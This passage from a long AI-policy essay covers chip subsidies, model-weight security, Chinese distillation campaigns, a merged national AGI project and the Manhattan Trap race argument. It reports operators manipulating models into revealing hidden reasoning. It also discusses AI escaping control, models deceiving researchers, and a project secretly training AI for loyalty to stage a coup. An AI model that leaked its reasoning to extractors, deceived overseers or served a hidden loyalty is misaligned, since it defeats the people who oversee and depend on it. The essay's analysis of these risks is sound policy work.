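The cheapest approach would be to attach conditions to existing tax breaks. If Congress denied the first-year deduction to any company that trained frontier models outside the coalition, a company with five gigawatts of American data centres would lose about $3 billion, by the Carnegie estimates. It could gain about $3.5 billion by building one gigawatt in the UAE, or less now that war has raised costs there. The threat of losing the deduction would therefore almost be enough to keep that gigawatt in the coalition. State tax incentives are worth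 about $17 billion to the same company, so conditions on them would easily be enough if the states acted together. These federal and state conditions would not speed AI up, because they would give companies no new money.

Subsidy conditions on location, security and safety spending look realistic, but a condition that directly slowed frontier development would need a much larger payment or the force of law. A six-month delay costs the Carnegie data centre $353 million, slightly more than the state tax incentives are worth. A company would therefore probably give up the tax break before agreeing to open six months late, though it would gladly pay for security guards, audits and outside testing to keep the tax break.

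The richest companies can also turn down a new subsidy if it comes with strict safety rules. Google might decline it while a smaller developer with large debts accepted, and the rules would then bind the companies least likely to be at the frontier. This is another reason to attach the rules to tax breaks that every company already claims.

The AI Now Institute says that companies like OpenAI sought government support with a few conditions attached, such as using renewable energy and following security measures, which shows what kind of conditions the industry finds easy to accept. It also says that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the government did not help enough. A company would gain little by leaving, according to the Carnegie model, so a government need not take such a threat very seriously.

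Conditions are only useful if the government enforces them. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9 per cent of Intel's shares in return for the company's federal funding. As part of the deal, it dropped all remaining milestones for Intel's CHIPS Act factories and declared the projects complete, because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. The shares rose in value from $8.9 billion to about $44.6 billion by July 2026, but the government can no longer withhold those payments if Intel's factories are late. It also now profits when chip sales grow, which may make it less willing to limit them.

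### Do subsidies entrench the largest firms?

The AI Now Institute argues that governments use the race with China to justify subsidies, export controls and light regulation that mainly benefit the dominant AI companies. Once a company's success becomes a national goal, politicians find it harder to regulate the company or let it fail. On this view, subsidies concentrate AI development in fewer projects as well as fewer countries.

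Cato makes a similar complaint from the opposite side of politics. It found at least $14.7 billion in claims for the chip tax credit in company filings up to November 2026. Intel accounted for two-thirds of that, and four companies for 90 per cent. The true concentration may be lower, because some of the largest investments are missing from the filings or hard to identify in them. Chip factories are also so expensive that any subsidy for them will go mostly to a few companies.

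The criticism is stronger for data centres. Tax breaks that grow with spending give the most to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which need them least. National programmes meant to reduce dependence on these companies may still help Nvidia, another dominant firm. Nvidia promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should have its own AI infrastructure, and sells the chips this infrastructure needs.

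Critics disagree about the remedy. Cato would let the chip credit expire and give data centres no subsidies or special taxes. That would remove some of the public money that speeds up AI, while leaving today's leading developers in place. Directing subsidies to smaller developers would spread power more widely, but it could bring more competitors into the race and pay for compute that nobody would otherwise have built.

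## Protecting model weights and research secrets

A Chinese laboratory can benefit from American chips without having any, by stealing a finished model, learning the methods used to build it, or training its own model on an American model's answers. This shrinks the coalition's lead even if its share of the world's chips stays the same. Better security can prevent some of this without adding any compute.

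### Weights, methods and outputs

The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Copying that much data out of a company's network undetected is difficult, but an attacker could do it. The thief would then have all the model's capabilities without needing the research team or the months of training, and could build on them, but would still need chips to run the model.

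Research methods are harder to protect. Companies keep secret their model designs, the order of their training steps, and much practical know-how. Toner notes that such a secret may be a single sentence in an internal message, and that researchers carry many of them in their heads when they change jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain these secrets. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods work best at large scale, so stolen methods may be worth less to a company that is short of chips.

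Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is often legitimate. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes adversarial when a company distils a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms. It can't copy a whole model, but it provides good training data and lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of development.

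Toner lists three recent thefts, none of which involved a frontier model's weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its methods. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. This was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

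### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

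Other accusations followed. In June Anthropic said that Alibaba had run the largest campaign yet, from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had started by early July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that customers normally don't see, without breaking into the company's systems.

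The US government has taken the companies' side. In an April memo, the White House science office accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA. It named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew about their activities, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

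Much of the evidence is account records that outsiders can't check, and the companies making the accusations compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported similar behaviour, so it seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place.

It is much less clear how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and that they are innovative themselves. The agencies estimate that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas frontier developers train on trillions of words. If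 distillation matters a great deal, it must be because the extracted data, such as worked examples of reasoning and programming, is of high quality.

Distillation can shorten the coalition's lead but probably can't eliminate it, because it works only on models that customers can use. Competitors can't distill a model that its developer still keeps for internal research, unless someone steals the weights.

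Developers are trying to detect distillers, check customers' identities and hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. This was OpenAI's own test, and it didn't cover ordinary answers, which are also useful for training. Blocking accounts has worked less well. Just Security describes new accounts replacing banned ones within hours, and Uren doubts that the United States can win this contest. Stricter checks also block some honest customers, which costs the developer revenue.

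### How secure the companies are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, each corresponding to a group of attackers. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop that group. The report also examines 38 kinds of attack and assesses which groups could carry out each one.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
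|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or below (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). But Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the more advanced state hackers. It did not believe that any leading developer had reached the level required.

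AI companies have been tightening security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs at the company. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its frontier laboratory.

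Harris and Harris (2025) give a more alarming account in *America's Superintelligence Project*, writing that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. They interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and special-forces soldiers, and visited data centres with some of the soldiers. They warn that data centres depend on Chinese-made components that could enable spying or sabotage, and that replacing these suppliers would take years. In an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, laboratory insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

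Most of these sources are anonymous, and parts of the text are blacked out, so readers can't test the strongest claims. The authors also use these claims to argue that the United States should prepare a secure, government-backed project to build superintelligence. If China had regularly obtained the best American weights, its models would probably not be six and a half months behind, unless the government kept the stolen weights to itself. The general warning is easier to believe because Anthropic's admission and the Financial Times report also support it.

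### A longer lead from the same compute

Forethought argues that better security effectively lengthens America's lead, because a lead that a rival could wipe out by stealing the weights is worth less than it appears. Suppose China is normally six months behind and steals the best American model once a year. The gap closes on the day of the theft and takes six months to reopen if China learns nothing else from the stolen model. Over the year, the lead averages four and a half months instead of six.

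Preventing that theft would add a month and a half to the average lead. The coalition's developers could gain the same amount by advancing faster, but they would need about 22 per cent more compute at current growth rates and would reach each dangerous capability a month and a half sooner. Security would leave the coalition with 96 of the 120 units in the hypothetical world used earlier, without speeding up the frontier. The average also understates the benefit, because a spy can choose when to act. A theft just as the coalition paused to make a dangerous system safe would eliminate the lead that allowed it to pause.

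Strict security may even slow frontier development. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can see. Researchers on an isolated network can't simply download new software or use an outside coding assistant. Vetting delays hiring, and teams that can't see each other's results may repeat each other's failed experiments.

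If these measures slowed a developer by 5 per cent, it would lose about eighteen days of progress a year. People who worry about the speed externality would welcome that delay, but it would also shrink the lead. After two and a half years it would cancel the month and a half gained by preventing the theft, assuming Chinese progress did not depend on American progress. In practice, a slower leader gives followers less to copy, so the lead would probably shrink by less.

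A company may refuse to accept this delay unless its American competitors have to as well. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris their guess was that the company expected only a light penalty for poor security but feared losing everything if it fell behind.

### Government standards and help

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the government should require AI companies to do more. Rosen said the companies would also need help, including classified assessments of the threat and expert staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach RAND's top security level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level. It aims to protect data centres while keeping researchers productive, so security would slow AI less if it succeeded.

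These measures don't require merging the companies, although Forethought thinks a single project might be easier to secure. Forethought suggests that the government could provide strong security for several developers, or require them to provide it at their own expense. The developers might well pay for it, given how much money they expect to make.

So far the government has mostly offered warnings. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the April memo also promised steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. But President Trump had already revoked the order that set security standards for model weights at data centres on federal land. In November 2026 his administration also repealed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on exporting weights.

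If Anthropic is right that no leading developer can yet withstand the best state hackers, a rule that allowed frontier training only at level 5 would stop that training in the United States until a developer complied. Some of the necessary work takes years, so the coalition could lose its whole lead. A government could limit the loss by announcing the standard well in advance and applying it first to the most capable models.

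Limits on who may use a model are easier to adopt. Anthropic refuses to sell to commercial customers in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though the resellers show how easily such a limit can be evaded. Limits on who may work at a laboratory could do far more harm. Harris and Harris write that many frontier researchers in the United States are Chinese nationals, and that China's government puts pressure on people through their families. Dismissing all of these researchers would slow American developers and send some of their best-informed staff to Chinese competitors.

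### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which is called open-weight release. Anyone can then download the weights without having to steal them, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* adds that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States.

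Supporters say that open-weight release keeps other countries on American technology. If a company in Indonesia can't download an American model to run on its own machines, it may choose a Chinese one. CSIS warned about this kind of shift when it assessed the Diffusion Rule. But the benefit is mainly influence over users, which doesn't increase the coalition's share of frontier development unless those users later pay for American services.

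Supporters of publishing model weights also value outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can, without the developer's permission, study a published model's internal workings as well as its answers. A developer could give researchers similar access to a secret model, but the developer would decide who gets that access.

Publishing an older model gives up less of the American lead. If Chinese laboratories are about six months behind, an American developer that publishes a model ten months behind the frontier gives them little they can't already match. Publishing its best model would immediately end its lead in that model. A waiting period before release could therefore protect most of the lead.

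It would do less to protect the public from misuse. A criminal or a small state may be years behind the frontier, and a ten-month-old model in 2028 could be more dangerous than any available today. Free models may also affect the pace of AI. They help smaller developers start further ahead, but they reduce what the leading companies can charge and therefore what they can spend on the next model.

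### Secrecy and safety problems

A company that guards its secrets well can also hide its mistakes. The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI only a year later, from The New York Times. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that laboratories were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. They add that China, which can spy on American companies, may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does.

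Toner replies that the information outsiders most need is rarely what a competitor would want to steal. Outsiders need to know the results of safety tests, what goals developers train their models to pursue, why developers think their precautions are sufficient, and how much of the developers' research AI already does. A company could disclose much of this without revealing how it trains its models. It could give the most sensitive results to the government alone, or let independent auditors inspect them on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

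The reply is persuasive for most safety information, but the two kinds of secret sometimes overlap. A rival who saw a report that an unreleased model had suddenly become much better at AI research would learn that such a jump is possible, and perhaps where to look for it. Auditors would add to the number of people who might leak secrets or be hacked, so they would need vetting too.

Monitoring meant to catch spies can also expose employees who want to report a danger. Toner supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect these employees, because existing laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and a dangerous training run may be legal.

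## A single national or allied project

Export controls, subsidies and better security leave several American companies competing at the frontier. A single project would replace those companies with one organisation run by the US government or a group of allies. Most of its proponents want it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can.

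This is centralisation by project. A merger would not by itself change the coalition's share of compute, which would stay at 96 of the 120 units in the hypothetical world used earlier. It could still change the coalition's lead over China, because one developer may advance faster or slower with their combined chips than five competing developers.

### Four designs

The most direct design is a project under the US government's control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how a president might create one without buying any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control who gets essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence. The government could claim so much of the country's compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is uncertain whether these powers extend that far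 without the approval of Congress or the courts.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partners would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to chips would be the main reason to join. But until the last projects joined, the partnership would add a competitor to the race.

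Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which would put them out of reach of almost every company. Cost has not forced a merger so far, and five American companies still compete at the frontier.

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a more detailed plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are important to chipmaking: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for much larger training runs. Half the compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

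Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Diffusion Rule, half a million H100s could reach that limit in about two months, so the limit would constrain all five leading American developers.

Votes would depend on investment, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other founders together. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all shares carried votes, the founders' combined 67 per cent would just meet the two-thirds vote requirement.

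Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model weights, and the founders' leaders could shut down the data centres with kill switches. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. He has also become more hesitant about the whole plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend.

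The plan invites other countries, including China, to join. If China joined, it would give up independent frontier training, which would greatly raise the coalition's share of frontier development. But members could also buy the best chips, so the coalition's share of compute might fall.

The last design merges only the largest training runs. In their Forethought note on merging the western projects, cited in earlier sections, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest that one body could do pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and test the results for safety. Many private companies would then adapt the models and sell the services. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and the body could not use a monopoly on AI services to enrich itself.

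This design would have worked better a few years ago. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason. The body would not control those stages, so companies would still race each other there. To prevent that, the body would have to limit the total compute that companies spend on adapting its models.

### The effect on pace

Based on figures for the end of 2025, a project that merged the five leading American-owned developers would have about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them, has alone. If a company's compute grew fivefold a year, the rate for frontier training compute, it would need about nine and a half months to grow by that factor (log 3.6 ÷ log 5 = 0.8 years).

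A government that also took over all the AI chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would have about seven times OpenAI's compute, equivalent to fifteen months of growth. But it would have to cut off many of those companies' other customers.

The gain from pooling could be smaller. The chips are in many places, which makes them harder to use for one large training run. Google also trains its models on chips of its own design, so staff would have to rewrite a lot of software before everyone could use all the chips. On the other hand, companies that keep their methods secret must repeat many of each other's experiments, which a merged project could avoid.

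Hadshar and Davidson list bureaucracy, less innovation and Chinese attempts at sabotage as things that would slow a merged project down. Tighter security would slow it further, as the previous section described.

Some commenters on the note think a merger would slow progress a great deal, and one called this the most important consideration missing from the note. Another argued that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, experiments and code, so a badly run organisation could make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget. This commenter thought a single project would probably be worse run than the best of several competitors. One author tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress than to speed it up, but could imagine changing their mind if the project had a lot more compute.

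The 3.6-fold figure makes it possible to compare the two effects roughly. Suppose that the separate companies would reach some dangerous capability in *T* months, that the merger itself costs *m* months of work, and that the project then advances more slowly by a fraction *d*. If pooling is worth 9.5 months, the project gets there in

*m* + (*T* − 9.5) / (1 − *d*) months.

| Months lost to the merger | Later slowdown | Capability one year away | Capability three years away |
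|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 6 months sooner | 4 months sooner |
| 3 | 30% | 5 months sooner | 5 months later |
| 6 | 30% | 2 months sooner | 8 months later |
| 6 | 50% | 1 month sooner | 23 months later |

Pooling speeds up development once, while bureaucracy slows it every month. A merger therefore tends to speed up AI that is already close and slow down AI that is further away. This is a problem because governments are most likely to merge the companies when they believe AGI is close. The one-year column probably overstates the speedup, since a larger training run takes months, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers.

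A single project could also slow down on purpose. If its researchers saw signs that a model was deceiving them, they could stop and investigate without losing customers to an American rival. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI mainly for this reason, and thinks even a few months' pause could be very valuable once AI is improving itself. But his plan would speed AI up first, because it would fund larger training runs and encourage TSMC and ASML to expand production.

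### The Manhattan Project comparison

Supporters often compare the idea to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation (AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*). In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

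The comparison is weak evidence that a merger would speed up AI. The wartime government paid for work that hardly anyone else was funding, whereas AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. One commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note thinks fusion power is a better parallel. In this commenter's account, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until one faction won most of the government funding for its reactor design and progress became very slow. Another commenter replied that fusion may have been too hard with the materials of the time, so slow progress could have caused the concentration of funding rather than resulted from it.

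*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. An AI project would be harder to hide, because other governments could watch its power use, chip orders and researchers' movements.

The two technologies also do harm in different ways. A president decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but Gibbons observes that the harm from AI comes when people misuse a model that a company has already released. A project that kept its models secret would be closer to the nuclear case, but it would also withhold most of the benefits.

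### Competition at home

If the companies merged, OpenAI would no longer be under pressure to cut corners to stay ahead of Anthropic. In the racing model described earlier, with the same settings and full enmity between *n* teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from six teams (five American and one Chinese) to two would lower it from 86 to 67 per cent. That probably overstates the benefit, because American companies surely fear each other's success less than they fear China's.

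Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and customers may prefer safer products if they can tell which ones are safer.

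One commenter objected that each additional project is another chance to build a catastrophically dangerous AI, and that one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An author replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and said they would worry less about an uncontrolled AI if other powerful systems could oppose it. They disagree largely about whether defenders could contain a single dangerous AI, since fewer projects would be safer if defenders could not.

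### China's response

Hadshar and Davidson expect that an American merger would probably intensify racing, because China might respond with a merger of its own. They would change their minds if China had too little compute to compete.

China could gain as much as the United States by merging its developers, even with far less compute, because the gain depends on how much more compute the merged project has than the country's largest developer. If the largest Chinese developer had a third of the compute that China could pool, merging would triple its compute, which equals about eight months' growth. The United States would gain nine and a half months. The US lead would grow by little more than a month, while both countries would reach dangerous capabilities at least eight months sooner, not counting any slowdown from bureaucracy.

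The United States would gain much more from a single project if China could not or would not merge its own companies. Chinese developers also compete with each other, and rivals such as Alibaba and DeepSeek might be as reluctant as American companies to share their staff and methods. The Chinese government can order them to cooperate but cannot ensure that they do it well.

### One target or several

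A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 41 per cent. A merged project as secure as one of those companies would have a 10 per cent chance, and better protection could lower it further.

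But the merger would also create a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that China might attack such a project harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. If the government spent heavily on the project, it could also employ more people than the separate companies did, and any of them could leak secrets. The 41 per cent figure also overstates the danger from separate companies, because a thief who gets only the fifth-best model learns less than one who gets the best.

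They conclude that a merger would do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. One commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. An author replied that the government could probably protect two to five projects against routine attacks by leading state hackers (RAND's security level 4). No leading company seems to have reached that level on its own, so the security of several projects would depend largely on whether the government actually protected them.

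### Who controls the project

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to do the clearest harm by concentrating power. It would have more resources than any separate company and no Western competitor to expose its misconduct. It would also be closer to the government. A president has limited time, so five companies would each keep more independence from the government than a single project would.

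The public could also lose access to AI. Competing companies have to sell good products soon and at a reasonable price, or they will lose customers. A single project could keep its best systems for itself or sell weaker ones at high prices. Allies without a frontier developer would depend even more on the US government than they do now.

In the worst case, the leaders of the project could secretly train its AI to be loyal to one person or group, then use it to stage a coup. An outside company with similar technology might find this hidden loyalty, but a single project would leave few independent experts able to look for it. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over the rest of the United States.

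MacAskill's coalition is partly an answer to this problem. Each member would insist on checks for fear of being shut out by the others. His draft treaty would also let members forbid the developer from making the AI loyal to any one country or person. Splitting the encrypted weights would stop one country from taking a stored copy. It would do less to protect a model in use, because a data centre needs usable weights to run it, and half of the project's compute would be in the United States.

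### Safeguards inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a single project, without saying whether governments should create one. The safeguards include protected channels for staff to report concerns, independent audits, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe, and a plan for how far AI may automate the project's own research. A geopolitics division would prepare for crises such as the theft of a model, and a separate team would develop ways to check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI.

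The rules for halting training are the most detailed. Any technical staff member who saw signs of extreme danger could have an officer on duty halt a training run, but would have to justify the halt soon after, perhaps within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If the problem was still unresolved after that, a board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

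The board would vote again before pre-training, after pre-training, before the project used the model internally and before it gave the model access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Going ahead would require more than a simple majority of the board.

If each of these four reviews took three weeks and the project trained one frontier model a year, the reviews would take up 23 per cent of its time. The slowdown would be smaller if other work continued during the reviews. But Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that longer pauses will probably be needed.

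Congress would need to give the board legal power. During the Manhattan Project, the Interim Committee only advised the president, and the four physicists who advised the committee were not full members. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project. Its members would be appointed in a similar way to the commissioners who regulate nuclear power, whom the president chooses and the Senate confirms.

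These safeguards mostly address accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside the proposal's scope, except that the board would have no say in how AI is used against other countries. Audits and whistleblower protections would make a secret loyalty harder to hide. But a president determined to misuse the project could appoint a friendly board, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey any checks once it had enormous power. Competing companies limit each other even when the government stops enforcing its rules.

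### "Probably net bad"

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging the Western projects is "probably net bad". They think the benefits are modest, because governments could regulate and secure several companies instead, while the danger of concentrated power is large and hard to remove. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than the number of projects.

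They would change their minds if they learned that only a single project could be made secure enough, that regulation would fail to restrain competing companies, or that China would not respond to a merger by speeding up. They would also change their minds if someone designed a single project that shared its technology widely and could not support a coup.

Whether someone should support a merger depends heavily on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger would remove a fifth of that risk but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would reduce that risk by only two points, but at 50 per cent the reduction would be ten points and they should support it. Hadshar and Davidson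 put the risk of losing control below 10 per cent, lower than many others in the field do.

Some people consider the whole question pointless because they expect a single project to emerge anyway. One of their arguments is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Hadshar and Davidson reply that there is room for two developers as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Another argument is that the leading company could automate its research and pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. They suggest that a government could prevent this by making the leader sell competitors the weights of an older model, trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.)

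If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold a year, a tenfold lead in effective compute equals about seven months of progress. Selling a model with that lead would limit the leader's power, but spies could then steal the weights from any buyer as well. The rule would protect competition at home at some risk to the lead over China.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual work. People who favour such a race assume that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

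A rival that expected an American ASI to disable its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have little reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very difficult. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety.

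If these assumptions are true, the developer would also be more likely to lose control of the AI. An AI could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that no other country could catch up, which would leave its developers very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge would gain the same dangerous power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent.

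With different numbers, racing can still be rational. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers a Chinese ASI as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will race. An agreement that both sides could verify would reverse that decision if it reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI to below 10 per cent.

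The payoffs also assume that winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. A government that wanted global dominance might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2. Both sides would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, and trust would not help. Katzke and Futerman exclude such governments by assuming that states mainly want to survive, which may not be true of every leader in Washington or Beijing.

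Katzke and Futerman's argument applies most directly to a project whose declared purpose is to reach ASI first. It is weaker against a coalition that merges its developers in order to slow down, although a rival might not believe that was the purpose. It is also weaker against people who expect AI to change military power gradually, but they have less reason to want a crash project. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to ASI.

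### What the US government has done

By late 2026 the US government had not set up such a project. Its closest programme is the Genesis Mission, the scientific research effort described earlier, which involves 15 federal agencies according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that universities lead 168 of them and companies 19, and that federal commitments exceed $5 billion. American officials compare the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but $5 billion is less than 1 per cent of what the largest technology companies expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

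The US government has also sought more influence over the companies without merging them. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force.

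Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group coordinates federal policy and has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the group will consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

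At its first meeting in October, the group asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). None of this gives the government command of the companies' chips or staff. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has also rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He argues that the United States should not back away while other countries carry on.

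## Limits on pace joined to a democratic lead

Chip controls and better security can raise the coalition's share or protect its lead, but they do little to slow its own developers. A government could keep those measures and also limit how fast American companies develop more capable models. In 2026 this idea gained support within those companies.

### The letter and the essays

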